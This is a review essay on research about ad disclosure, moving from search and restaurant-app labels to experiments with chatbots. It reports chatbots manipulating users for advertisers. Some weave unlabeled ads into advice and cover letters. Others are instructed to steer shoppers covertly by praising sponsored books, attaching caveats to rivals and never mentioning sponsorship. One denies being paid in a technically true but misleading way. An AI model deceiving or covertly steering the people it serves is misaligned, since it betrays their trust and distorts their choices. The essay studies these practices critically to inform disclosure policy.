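In June 2013 the FTC asked search engines to set ads apart with more prominent shading, a clear border or both. Search Engine Land's *After FTC Guidelines, Ad Demarcations In Search Engine Results Have Become More Muted* reports that a couple of years later, all but one of the major search engines had instead removed the shading. Google had replaced it with a small yellow "Ad" icon.

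The FTC then commissioned a study of what better labels could do, and its staff published the results in 2017 as "Blurred Lines". Johnson, Jansen and colleagues designed the study and analyzed the results in 2014 and 2015, with support from FTC staff (*Analyzing advertising labels*, 2018). The study is unusual because it tested search ads and sponsored articles on the same people.

*Analyzing Advertising Labels* reports that the researchers used real pages they had captured from search engines and online magazines. Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are* describes eight sets of pages, four from search engines and four from media sites with native advertising. Half were for desktop computers and half for phones. The researchers interviewed 48 people and tracked their eye movements as they used the pages.

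One group, which had 24 people according to MediaPost's *FTC: 'Common Sense' Techniques Improve Ad Disclosures*, saw the ads as they had originally appeared, or close to it. The other group saw the same ads with disclosures that the researchers had made more prominent, legible or clear. National Law Review's *Reading Between Blurred Lines* lists some of the modifications, which included changing "Sponsored" to "Ad", giving labels new colors and fonts, and changing the background shading. These modest changes did not require redesigning the page or interrupting the reader.

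People recognized the ads more often in the modified versions. The FTC concluded that such changes "can greatly increase the likelihood" that people recognize both search ads and native ads. This suggests that many people who miss an ad would recognize it if it were labeled better, and that low recognition results partly from how companies design their pages.

The study was small, though, and the FTC itself called it exploratory. With 24 people in each group and about half of them recognizing an ad, recognition has to change by nearly 30 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A 10-point improvement could easily go undetected, even though it would matter a great deal to a search engine with a billion users. Where a page got a new word and new shading at the same time, the comparison also can't show which of them helped. The study is good evidence that the labels of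 the time could be improved, but it gives little support for any particular font or color.

### Inferring deception from choices

The strongest evidence against worrying about whether users recognize commercial content comes from an experiment that didn't use a survey. For *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, Sahni and Nair (2016) worked with Zomato, a restaurant-search company that was about to introduce ads in its Android app. For about six weeks in 2014, the app randomly assigned 265,975 users in large cities in South Asia and the Middle East to one of six versions.

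One version had no ads. In the other five, the app inserted a paid listing into the search results, always in the same position and without reordering the restaurants around it. One of these gave the paid listing no label, so it looked exactly like the other listings. Two used labels that were common at the time, either "Ad" or "Sponsored". The last two used the same words and added a colored highlight around the whole listing, which made it hard to miss.

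Sahni and Nair reason that an ad deceives people if they behave differently than they would if well informed. Nobody can observe the same person in both states, but an experiment can compare similar groups. Users who saw an unlabeled ad stand in for people who don't know they are looking at an ad, and users who saw a highlighted one stand in for people who do. The labels are failing if users who saw ordinary labels act like the first group, while there is no sign of deception if they act like the second.

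The researchers recorded whether users visited the advertised restaurant's page in the app and whether they tapped the button to call it.

| What the app showed | Clicked the ad | Visited the restaurant's page | Called the restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ad | – | 0.83% | 0.030% |
| Ad without a label | 0.47% | 1.10% | 0.031% |
| "Ad" | 0.51% | 1.15% | 0.068% |
| "Sponsored" | 0.47% | 1.17% | 0.052% |
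| "Ad", highlighted | 0.52% | 1.14% | 0.047% |
| "Sponsored", highlighted | 0.57% | 1.26% | 0.058% |

Across the five versions with ads, visits to the advertised restaurant's page rose by 41% and calls by about 68%. But the unlabeled ad increased visits without increasing calls. About 3 users in 10,000 called the restaurant when its ad had no label, the same as when it had no ad. About 6 in 10,000 called with ordinary labels, and about 5 in 10,000 with highlighted labels. The difference between no label and an ordinary label was statistically significant, but the difference between ordinary and highlighted labels was not. Labeling the ad "Sponsored" instead of "Ad" made no detectable difference either.

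Ordinary labels passed Sahni and Nair's test. The label doubled the number of calls, although the usual concern is that companies hide labels because people avoid ads. Sahni and Nair's explanation is that diners treat advertising as a signal of quality, perhaps because a bad restaurant would gain little from paying for customers who never come back, and if so, a restaurant wastes money by hiding its label.

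They also checked whether the ads had tricked people into choosing a restaurant, but users' behavior didn't look like that of people who had been tricked. About 85% of the users who reached a restaurant's page by clicking its ad went on to look at other restaurants, compared with about 73% of those who reached it through the ordinary listing. Almost all the extra calls came from people who had seen the ad, not clicked it, and later opened the same restaurant's ordinary listing.

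### What counts as harm

Yeşim Orhun discussed the paper at a conference that the FTC held with the journal *Marketing Science* in September 2016. Orhun (2016) began with one criterion in the FTC's policy on deception, whether consumers would have chosen differently without the deception, and asked "than what?" People who saw an ad could be compared with people who saw no ad or a different kind of ad.

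The result depends on the comparison group. Relative to no ads, the labeled ads roughly doubled calls. That shows that advertising works, which few people would call a harm in itself. Orhun's second question was therefore whether deception causes the difference. Testing this requires showing the ad to both groups and varying only their awareness that it is an ad, which was the purpose of Sahni and Nair's labels.

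Disclosure also changed which restaurants people called. When the app didn't disclose that some listings were ads, calls shifted toward restaurants with lower ratings and toward those that more people had rated. The evidence is marginal (a joint p-value of 0.07), but it is the closest the experiment comes to measuring harm, and it suggests that undisclosed ads led people to choose slightly worse restaurants.

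Orhun was less convinced by the evidence on clicks. The experiment didn't vary where the organic listings appeared, and they may have been further down the page than the ads. People who scroll a long way to reach a restaurant have already passed many others, so they may stop searching sooner for reasons unrelated to advertising. She also wondered why the signal of quality would work only on people who arrived through the organic listing. For people who clicked on the ad, a label made no significant difference to whether they called. Even so, she agreed with the main conclusion that people's response to ordinary native ads did not resemble their response to deceptive ones.

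Sahni and Nair also argue that the interests of regulators, advertisers and the platform are aligned, because consumers value clear labels and clear labels bring in business. Zomato apparently agreed, since it labeled its mobile ads "Sponsored" when it launched them in November 2014 and added a picture and logo to make them stand out. But Sahni and Nair warn against extending the finding to ads that are annoying, out of place or badly labeled, and say people may respond differently to paid articles on news sites.

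Because calls were rare, the finding of no significant difference between ordinary and highlighted labels does not rule out a large effect. The data are compatible with the highlight raising calls by about 13% or cutting them by about 44%. A cut of that size would mean that many people were calling restaurants only because they had overlooked an ordinary label.

The other problem is that a highlight can at most ensure that users notice the label. If some users took "Sponsored" to mean that Zomato recommended the restaurant, they would call more often when they saw the word. Highlighting it wouldn't correct them, so they would behave the same way with or without the highlight, and the test would find no deception. Misreading is unlikely to explain all of the extra calls, because "Ad" is hard to mistake for a recommendation and produced at least as many. But the design compares people who saw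 a label with people who saw a bigger one, so it doesn't show whether either group knew who paid for what.

### How people can fail the test and still not be misled

Findings on whether users recognize search ads are less contradictory than they seem. About half of British search users can't identify a sponsored link, and most Germans couldn't mark the ads on a results page, but Zomato's users behaved much as if the labels were obvious.

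Surveys and experiments answer different questions. Suppose 1,000 people searching for a purifier see a paid listing for the Halden, and half of them miss the label. A survey would put recognition at 50%. But most of the 500 who missed the label would have scrolled past the Halden anyway, and most of the others would still have looked at it if they had known it was an ad. If 10 of them would have chosen something else, the ad has misled 1% of the people who saw it. These numbers are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. On Zomato, only about one user in 200 clicked on the ad.

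People can also fail a marking test and still respond to labels. Lewandowski's research group showed this with the same 1,000 Germans. They asked people to imagine looking for a calamari recipe and to mark the results they would click. Everyone saw the same results in the same order, but for half of them the first two carried ad labels and yellow shading. Among the people who had made mistakes or marked nothing useful in the earlier tasks, 58% chose the first result when it looked organic, and 40% chose it when it looked like an ad. Among the 96 people whose marks had all been correct, the drop was more than twice as large, from 64% to 22%.

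The same experiment also gives some evidence that recognition matters. People who could identify ads chose the labeled result about half as often as people who couldn't. The label put people off in this experiment but attracted them on Zomato. Part of the reason may be that a restaurant's ad tells people something about the restaurant, whereas it is hard to see why anyone would pay to advertise a squid recipe without an ulterior motive. The German participants also only said what they would click, and didn't have to cook the recipe they chose. Clicks alone therefore can't show whether people have understood a label.

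Edelman and Gilchrist's result doesn't conflict with the Zomato result either. They found no significant difference between "Sponsored links" and "Ads", and Sahni and Nair found none between "Sponsored" and "Ad". The label that stood out in the earlier experiment, "Paid Advertisement", wasn't tested on Zomato. Edelman and Gilchrist also measured clicks, which on Zomato were a poor guide to what people finally did. About 30% of the people who clicked an ad there would have reached the restaurant's page without it.

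The settings also differed. Zomato showed a single list on a phone, with the label attached to the listing it described, while Google's laptop page had paid and unpaid items in four or five places. Zomato's users were choosing dinner, whereas the German participants were taking a test. The Zomato field experiment is much better evidence about whether labels changed real choices, but it doesn't show how many users recognized the ads, because a minority who noticed the labels could have produced most of the extra calls.

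### What an AI answer keeps and what it loses

Zomato's users had considerable protection besides labels. The ad was a separate listing, so a label could cover all of it. The other restaurants stayed on the screen in their usual order, and each had a rating and reviews written by diners, not by the advertiser. Checking was also easy, because another restaurant's menu, photos and reviews were one tap away, and most people who clicked an ad did check.

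A row of product cards in an AI answer keeps most of this. The shopper can see that one card is an ad, compare it with the other four and open any of them. But five cards offer much less choice than a list that continues as long as the user scrolls. If the paid card has pushed out the purifier that would have been fifth, the shopper won't find it further down, whereas the ad on Zomato didn't remove anything from the list.

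When an ad is written into the text of an answer, the shopper loses both a separate listing that could carry a label and an unpaid listing to check. Zomato's ads worked mainly by sending people to the restaurant's organic listing, where they could judge it by the same information as every other restaurant. A chatbot that praises the Halden's night mode in the middle of its advice gives the shopper no separate, unpaid description of the product. An ad inside an AI summary on a search page falls in between, since users can still scroll down to the ordinary results.

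Steering most distorts how an assistant presents alternatives and reviews. Zomato's experiment changed one listing and left the competing listings unchanged, whereas an assistant that favors the Halden also selects which complaints about the Brisa and the Mori to pass on. The shopper still sees all three purifiers, but the information for comparing them comes from a party with an interest in which one the shopper buys.

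Shoppers can always open a browser and read independent reviews, but how likely they are to do so varies. Zomato's users were already browsing, and looking at one more restaurant was part of what they had come to do. Many people ask an assistant because they don't want to read twenty reviews. They can ask a follow-up question in a few seconds, but the answer comes from the same assistant.

Sahni and Nair's method would still work for product cards and, with some effort, for ads woven into an answer, since an experimenter can highlight a promotional sentence or remove its label. It is harder to apply to steering, which leaves nothing obvious to highlight. An experimenter would have to show people what the answer would have been without the payment, a step the Zomato experiment didn't need.

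## Experiments with ads written into chatbot answers

In the experiments on articles and search pages, the ad was always a separate item, either a whole article or a whole listing. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues tested ads that were part of the advice itself. They used the chatbot described at the start, which picks a product to suit the topic of the conversation and works it into the reply. The study was published in a journal in 2025, but a few of the counts below come from a 2024 draft, whose numbers differ slightly.

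### A chatbot with something to sell

The 179 participants, all U.S. residents, thought they were judging the chatbot's personality. Each spent about half an hour on the study. They did three assigned tasks, such as planning meals, writing a story or drafting a cover letter, then did a task of their own and used the chatbot freely for a few minutes. A typical participant sent 20 messages.

The team randomly assigned people to six groups of 28 to 31. Three groups used GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, and three used the older and weaker GPT-3.5. For each model, one group saw no ads, one saw unlabeled ads and one saw labeled ads.

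The ads varied a lot in how obvious they were. The chatbot might suggest MyFitnessPal, a calorie-tracking app, to someone who wanted a diet and exercise routine. If someone wanted code for a personal website, it might include a link to LinkedIn in the code, as if filling in a placeholder.

In the labeled groups, every reply that contained an ad had a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right. Clicking it opened a window that explained why the user was seeing the ad, listed the products advertised in the conversation and showed the software's profile of the user. The team based this design on the labels used by Google's search engine and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The link applied to the whole reply, typically nearly 400 words for GPT-4o, so a user who didn't click couldn't tell which sentence was the ad.

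### Seeing the product and missing the ad

| What the researchers counted | Among whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed products or brands in the replies | The four groups with ads | 67% to 88%, depending on the group |
| Noticed the "Sponsored" link | The 58 people with labels | 51.7% |
| Clicked the link | The 58 people with labels | 2 people |
| Asked the chatbot about the advertising | People who saw ads | About 18 people |
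| Thought they could tell when a chatbot was advertising | All 179 participants | 35% |

Most people who saw ads noticed the products, but fewer thought of them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Another noticed Marvel in a story and thought it was relevant. Some people with more experience of chatbots recognized the ads immediately, and one wrote that the chatbot "absolutely was instructed to advertise to me".

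The evidence for "fewer" is weaker than the numbers in the table. It comes partly from comments like these and partly from the 67% of participants who trusted the chatbot. But that 67% includes people who saw no ads, so it can't show that the others missed the ads.

The last row of the table measures how confident participants were that they could recognize ads, not how well they did, and it includes participants who were shown no ads. About as many participants said they couldn't tell when a chatbot was advertising as said they could. The rest said it would depend on whether they had asked for a recommendation or whether the product seemed out of place. That is sensible, because there is an obvious reason to mention a brand in shopping advice but not in a cover letter.

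Tang and Shin (2026), two members of the team, write in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that half of the participants in the labeled group did not notice "the presence of advertising language". That overstates the result, because participants were asked about the "Sponsored" icon. The 51.7% figure measures whether they noticed the disclosure, and the rate of ad recognition could be higher or lower.

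The share of people who reported noticing the "Sponsored" link may overstate how many noticed it, because people sometimes remember labels they never saw. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of the control group reported seeing an AI label when there hadn't been one. If as many people falsely remembered the "Sponsored" link, the share who noticed it would be much lower than half. The two labels aren't equivalent, since people who know they are talking to an AI can easily imagine having seen a label that said so. But Tang and colleagues could have measured the false-alarm rate for the "Sponsored" link by asking the 61 people who saw the same kind of ads without a label whether they had noticed one. The sample is also small, so the true share who would report noticing the label could be anywhere from about 39% to 65%.

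Tang and Shin suggest some ways to spot ads in a chatbot's answers. One is to be more suspicious of new or little-known products, because a model trained on text from the internet will often mention famous brands unprompted. This rule might catch an ad for a start-up, but it would miss ads for well-known companies, such as those for Nike, LinkedIn and Coursera in Tang and Shin's own experiment. The participant who noticed Coursera was reassured by its fame.

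### Ads in text that people take away

Some of the ads appeared in text that participants might have wanted to use elsewhere. When one participant, a teacher, asked for help with a cover letter, the chatbot's draft said the applicant used "platforms like Canva", a design tool, to make classroom materials. Tang and colleagues think the chatbot probably embellished the letter to fit the ad in. The participant quoted the passage as a problem, but another applicant could easily have sent the letter with the ad in it.

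If a chatbot writes an ad into a job application letter, the "Sponsored" link stays in the chat when the applicant copies the text, so the employer has no way of knowing that the letter contains an ad. The applicant also vouches for a product they may never have used. The article and search experiments had no equivalent of this problem. A better label in the chat could warn the applicant but wouldn't reach the employer. For letters, code and other text that users will pass on, it seems simpler to keep ads out altogether.

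### Asking the chatbot instead of clicking

Only two people clicked the label, or 3% of those who could have. About 18 asked the chatbot something related to the advertising, which is 15% of those who could have asked, even if the 18 came from all four groups with ads. Most of those who asked wanted the ads removed. One typed "remove the portion about nike, please". Another pointed out that the chatbot had mentioned a company called Vital Choice three times and asked whether it was a "spokesbot".

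Clicks are a poor measure of whether people noticed the label, since 28 of the about 30 people who said they had noticed it didn't click. Almost nobody opened the linked window that named the advertised products, so almost nobody saw the only part of the disclosure that could have told them which part of an answer was paid for.

Telling the chatbot to stop advertising worked better with GPT-4o, which responded to users' frustration by prioritizing help over ads, than with GPT-3.5, which had trouble removing them. One participant repeatedly told the chatbot not to put product links in a cover letter, but the final version still referred to a website. In a test of language models without human participants, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found that a short prompt from the user could defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models, though this helps only users who notice the advertising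 and know what to type.

Asking a chatbot whether it is being paid is riskier than asking it to stop advertising. When one participant asked, the chatbot said no. "It LIED to me," the participant wrote, complaining that it had tried to mislead with something "technically true". A language model doesn't receive money, so it can deny being paid without saying anything literally false, even when advertisers pay the company that runs it. This participant eventually saw through the denial, but someone who believed it would have been more confident in the recommendation than if they had never asked.

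A single complaint doesn't show how often chatbots mislead people in this way. The experiment also doesn't show whether being able to ask questions helps people recognize ads, because everyone was free to ask and many of those who did had evidently noticed the ads already. A proper test would compare people who can question the chatbot with people who can only read the same answers, and would vary whether the chatbot tells the truth about the payment.

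### Why the ads made the answers look better

People who used GPT-4o with unlabeled ads rated it more helpful and credible than people who used it without ads did. They also viewed the products about 19% more positively than any other group did.

The participants' comments suggest a reason. Some took the brand names and links in the ads for sources, and one wrote that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". Specific suggestions can also feel more useful than general ones. Someone told to "log your meals in MyFitnessPal" can start right away, whereas someone told to "keep track of what you eat" must first work out how.

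The human participants, who didn't know to look for ads, gave the version with ads higher ratings, but the ads don't seem to have made the answers better in other ways. Tang and colleagues ran standard tests of reasoning, math and coding on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and found that serving ads made it slightly worse at some of them. When GPT-4o graded the smaller model's answers to a broader set of questions, it gave the version with ads lower marks in every category.

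Two other differences between the chatbots could have raised the ratings of the version with ads. That version tailored its suggestions to a profile of the user, and the ad-free chatbot had no instruction to recommend anything specific. To separate these differences from the effect of advertising, the experiment needed another chatbot that gave specific, personalized recommendations that nobody had paid for. With only about 30 people in each group, chance could also explain the ratings. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that people like advertising when they don't notice it.

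The higher ratings also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 inserted ads clumsily enough that one participant called it "more of a salesperson", and people viewed the products it advertised more negatively.

With GPT-4o, participants who saw labeled ads rated the chatbot lower on every scale than those who saw unlabeled ads, but they still found it more helpful and credible than the ad-free group did. The lower ratings are roughly what the persuasion knowledge model predicts, and some participants said they felt angry or tricked when they noticed the disclosure. Only about half of the participants shown labeled ads noticed the link, so ratings probably fell more among those who did than the group's average suggests.

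People's opinions of the ads worsened mainly after they had rated the chatbot, when the survey began asking about products and advertising. These questions seem to have served as a disclosure that nobody could overlook. The earlier ratings are therefore a poor guide to what people would think of the chatbot if they knew how it worked.

People also seem to dislike the idea of such ads. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) includes an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 31 called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and only 2 called them acceptable. More than half expected to see them within a year. Their most common concern was that ads would make answers less trustworthy and objective. The survey is very small, but its results are consistent with the experiment. People can object to paid recommendations and still rate an answer containing one highly if they don't know it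 is there. A company that looks only at satisfaction scores could therefore wrongly conclude that users accept the ads.

### Would real ads be easier or harder to spot?

The ads in the experiment were probably easier to spot than commercial ones would be. The software tried to advertise in every reply where the product was remotely relevant, and it mentioned products about eight times in an average conversation, or roughly two in every five replies. The participant who asked about Vital Choice became suspicious because the name kept appearing. The software also picked each product at random from a list for the topic, so some ads fit badly. If a company placed one well-chosen ad in a long conversation, users would find it much harder to notice.

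Nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT, which didn't carry ads at the time. Some recognized the ads because they knew chatbots didn't normally answer this way. That clue will disappear if paid recommendations become normal, though people may learn other clues.

The ads were probably also harder to spot because participants had no reason to expect advertising and weren't about to spend any money. In a 2024 survey about ads in AI-generated search results, participants often failed to notice brand or product placements when they weren't expecting any. Users today have more reason to expect ads, but they may expect them in the wrong place. Tang and Shin note that OpenAI has promised not to let ads alter ChatGPT's replies. Someone who has heard this and assumes that every assistant works the same way will look for ads in separate boxes, not in the text.

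The models tested are badly out of date, and it isn't clear how newer ones would change the results. GPT-4o's ads were harder to notice than GPT-3.5's, but it also dropped them more readily when users complained. Newer models may well do both better. If so, the gap would grow between users who suspect ads and users who don't, because the first group could get rid of the ads by asking, while the second would find them harder to notice. This is a guess, since there are only two models to compare.

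Tang and colleagues conclude that conventional web disclosures are not enough on their own. Their experiment supports this for the one label they tested, a small link at the end of a long reply. It provides little evidence about a label beside the advertised product, a highlighted sentence or a chatbot that announces its ads in words.

### Ads inside AI search summaries

Search engines now often answer a query with an AI-written summary at the top of the page (Google calls its version an AI Overview), and they have begun to put ads in these summaries. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Liao, Sun and Evans, 2026) reports an online experiment with 303 participants on whether users recognize such ads. The experiment had eight versions, with the ad in one of four positions and either with or without a disclosure.

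People were less likely to recognize the ad when it was inside the AI overview, even when it had a disclosure. Those who didn't recognize it were more likely to say they would buy the product. The researchers presented the work at an advertising conference in March 2026. Their abstract doesn't give the recognition rates, so it doesn't show how large the gap was.

The result fits the CARE model. An ad in a summary sits in a block of text that seems to come from the search engine, so readers have few clues besides the disclosure that it is an ad. Here, the disclosure didn't make up for the ad's position.

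Each of the eight versions had only about 38 participants, so a difference between two versions would generally have to reach around 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The experiment is therefore better at showing that position matters than how much the disclosure helped in each position.

False alarms are a problem here too. The abstract doesn't mention a version without ads, so it's hard to tell whether the overview made people worse at spotting ads or just less willing to call anything an ad. In a hypothetical example, 50% of people identify a paid search listing as an ad, but 30% say the same about an unpaid listing. For mentions in an overview, the figures are 30% and 10%. Subtracting the false alarms leaves 20 percentage points in both cases, even though the raw figures make the overview look much worse.

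It is even less certain whether the overview misled people into wanting the product. As in the article experiments, the people who recognized the ad may have differed from the rest to begin with. For example, people who already liked the brand may have been keener to buy and less inclined to think of the message as an ad. An overview might also make a product more appealing by lending it some authority, whether or not people realize that the mention is paid.

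Labels didn't deter customers on Zomato or, on average, in the studies that Eisend and colleagues pooled. The lower purchase intention among people who recognized the ads in this experiment could therefore be specific to AI summaries, or those people might have been less inclined to buy anyway. Stated intentions are also weaker evidence than what people choose when they get to keep it, which Salvi and colleagues measured in their book-shopping experiments.

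## Experiments in which the assistant steers the choice

The chatbot that Tang and colleagues built always had to mention the product it was advertising. An assistant can also steer users toward one option by how it describes all of them, without adding anything to its answer. Salvi and colleagues tested how strongly this affects people choosing a book, and whether they notice.

### The bookshop

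The 2,012 participants were Americans who read e-books at least once or twice a week. About three-quarters of them also used an AI assistant at least a few times a week, so they weren't new to chatbots. Each picked one book from a catalog of 5,495 popular Kindle titles and expected to receive it. (The researchers later found they couldn't deliver e-books and paid out the price instead, but nobody knew this at the time.)

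The software randomly designated a fifth of the books "sponsored". No publisher had paid, and on average the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others. Without any influence, people would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, a baseline that real shoppers never see. Anything above that is the effect of the promotion, which is close to the difference in probabilities that Qiu and Mei use to define commercial influence.

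The first study, in January 2026, had three groups of about 400 people. One group used an ordinary search page that listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top. The second chatted with an assistant that answered each request with a row of five books, with the sponsored one first and the catalog's description under each book. The third had the same chat, but the researchers instructed the model to write the descriptions itself, make the sponsored book much more attractive than the rest, and never mention sponsorship.

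The second study, in February, added two groups of the same size. In one, the model still pushed the sponsored books, but the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". In the other, the model had to push the sponsored books without arousing suspicion. The chat participants were split about equally among five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

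Afterwards, the survey asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, toward which books.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of the books they named that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
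| Chat with persuasion, warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat changed the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by only 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The model's words raised the share by another 34 points. All five models had this effect, with between 48% and 68% of participants choosing a sponsored book.

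### Few people suspected anything

Detection accuracy is roughly the product of the two columns before it, because people who reported no bias scored zero. In the group that faced open persuasion, 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. The product, 0.223 × 0.801, is about 0.179.

Failing to suspect bias lowered the score far more than naming the wrong books did. If everyone who reported bias had named only sponsored books, the score would have risen from 17.9% to 22.3%. If everyone had reported bias and named books as accurately as the people who actually did, it would have been 80%. The second figure is optimistic, because the people who reported bias were probably more perceptive than the rest. But the sponsored book was fairly easy to name once someone suspected bias, because it came first in the row and usually had the longest and most enthusiastic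 description.

The 22.3% figure overstates how many people noticed the persuasion, because about 11% of people in the first two groups reported bias even though they read neutral descriptions. Those groups aren't a perfect control, since their sponsored books got the best positions. However, only 24.4% of the books that search users named were sponsored, and random guessing would have got about 20%. If 10.7% is the background rate of suspicion in a chat, only about 12 percentage points of the 22.3% reflect recognition of the open persuasion.

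For the hidden persuasion, the same subtraction gives 4 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the books that people in that group named were sponsored, so some of them did notice the persuasion, but at most about one in ten.

People recognized open persuasion more often than they recognized mere placement. That fits the CARE model, in which readers can recognize an ad from its tone alone when there is no disclosure. Hidden persuasion was also less effective, moving 21% of choices beyond the chance rate, half as many as open persuasion did. A company might well accept the smaller effect, because complaints would be rare.

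Ratings wouldn't reveal the steering either. On a five-point scale, people rated their experience 4.16 in both the chat with neutral descriptions and the chat with open persuasion. They were also about equally confident that their book suited them.

### Running down the rivals

Salvi and colleagues listed eleven tactics the models might have used and had three newer language models check every book description for them. They counted a tactic only when all three found it. Two researchers coded a sample by hand, and their answers mostly matched the models'.

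Under open persuasion, the models used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and almost none of its rivals, a gap of 96 percentage points. They also tied the sponsored book to the shopper's stated tastes more often, by 65 points. They rarely made outright false claims.

The models added caveats, such as "not for everyone", to rival books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones. They also gave rivals flat descriptions that read like a genre label 42 points more often. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a rival. In the hidden version, they mostly dropped the flat descriptions and toned down the personal appeals, but they still added caveats to rivals 38 points more often than to sponsored books.

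The researchers then estimated how each tactic was related to the final choice. In simplified form, their model is

chance of choosing a sponsored book = baseline + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁

Each Δ measures how unequally the assistant used one tactic in a conversation. Δ is 0 if the assistant treated all the books alike and 1 if it used the tactic entirely in the sponsored book's favor. The baseline depends on the participant's group and on which language model they talked to. The β for caveats about rivals was 21 percentage points, compared with 19 for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 for personalization. Praise was not significantly related to choice.

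Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models steered shoppers more by diminishing the alternatives than by talking up the sponsored book. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The experimenters randomly assigned people to groups, but the model chose its tactics in response to each conversation. Suppose someone asks for a funny mystery set in Iceland, and the catalog has only one. If that book happens to be sponsored, the model can truthfully attach caveats to the other four, and the choice would be attributed to those caveats even though the shopper would have picked the book anyway.

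Praise could also matter more than the analysis suggests. The models praised nearly every sponsored book, which left few conversations without praise for comparison. When the researchers added measures of length and style to the same statistical model, no single tactic remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Settling the question would require an experiment that randomly assigns which tactics the assistant is told to use.

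The caveats are a problem for labeling whether or not they were the main cause. As in the air purifier example, a label on the sponsored book does not cover what the assistant wrote about the other four. To undo the steering, a shopper would have to raise their opinion of those four books, which have no label.

An assistant can also steer the choice through the questions it asks before recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports a simulation of 40 shopping tasks in which a language model made the final choice. The model chose the sponsored product in 40% of the tasks after neutral questions and in 70% after one-sided questions. All 12 of the changed choices were worse for the simulated shopper. For example, an assistant might ask a purifier buyer about noise at night but not about the price of filters. The simulation had no human shoppers,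 so it shows only that the method can work on a language model. But this method leaves even less to label, because a question about noise is reasonable on its own.

### Testing the claim that labels fail

The most discouraging result in the experiment seems to be that 55.5% of the labeled group still chose a sponsored book, despite having both a warning and a label. Salvi and colleagues infer that disclosure modeled on existing e-commerce standards is "necessary but far from sufficient".

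The disclosure did improve recognition, though. It raised detection accuracy from 17.9% to 35.1% and the share who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%. The near doubling of accuracy is a large effect compared with those in the article experiments.

Its effect on choices is uncertain. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points, which would remove more than a third of the assistant's influence, to a rise of 3.8. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one that would matter to a large shop.

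The interval does support the more limited claim that this disclosure left most of the steering in place. Even with a fall of 15.2 points, about 46% of people would still have chosen a sponsored book, more than twice the chance rate.

The results also differed by model, which adds to the uncertainty. With four of the five models, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 3 to 14 percentage points lower in the labeled group, but with GPT-5.2 it was 12 points higher. Each group had only about 80 people per model, so this may be noise. GPT-5.2 may also have promoted the sponsored books more strongly when it was no longer required to conceal the promotion.

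The cause of the changes is also unclear because the labeled group differed from the unlabeled one in several ways. The researchers added the warning and the label together. They also dropped the ban on mentioning sponsorship and told the model to disclose it whenever it discussed a sponsored book in its own messages. Some models then presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which may have reduced the label's effect. The two groups also came from different studies, run about two weeks apart, so random assignment didn't guarantee that they were alike.

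The experiment also doesn't show that labels work worse in a chat than on a search page, because no search group had labels. A labeled search group couldn't have shown much of a drop, since unlabeled placement on the search page barely raised choices above chance. Adding two chat groups, one with only the label and one with only the warning, would have been more useful.

The most serious problem with using the survey to measure recognition is that it asked about "bias". A person who saw "Sponsored" on a book, understood it and thought the arrangement was fair could truthfully answer no and score zero. The 35.1% figure therefore measures how many people thought the recommendations were biased and knew in which direction. The share who knew that some books were sponsored could be much higher, but the survey did not ask about that. The article experiments had a similar problem, because some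 readers may have taken "advertising" to mean only display ads.

Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people may have noticed the label without applying it to the chatbot's advice. If so, they may even have recognized the ad, but they didn't understand that the description of every book, including the unsponsored ones, was part of the sales pitch. This is a good hypothesis, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the possibility that people understood and didn't mind, as Sahni and Nair concluded about diners who called advertised restaurants.

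### A book or a dollar

The dollar offers help tell these apart. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and the researchers repeated the offer after revealing which books were sponsored and explaining the purpose of the experiment.

| Group | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
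| Chat, sponsored book first | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
| Chat with persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and label | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

The differences in the first column are small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of real conviction, since people who had given in to pressure would have been quick to take the money.

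But more than 60% of people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the cash. Most participants evidently didn't care much which book they got, and people who don't care are easier to steer. The dollar test can show that steering didn't leave people with books they valued much less, but not whether the same would be true of a laptop or a loan. The keep rates also combine people who chose sponsored books with people who didn't, which dilutes any difference between the two.

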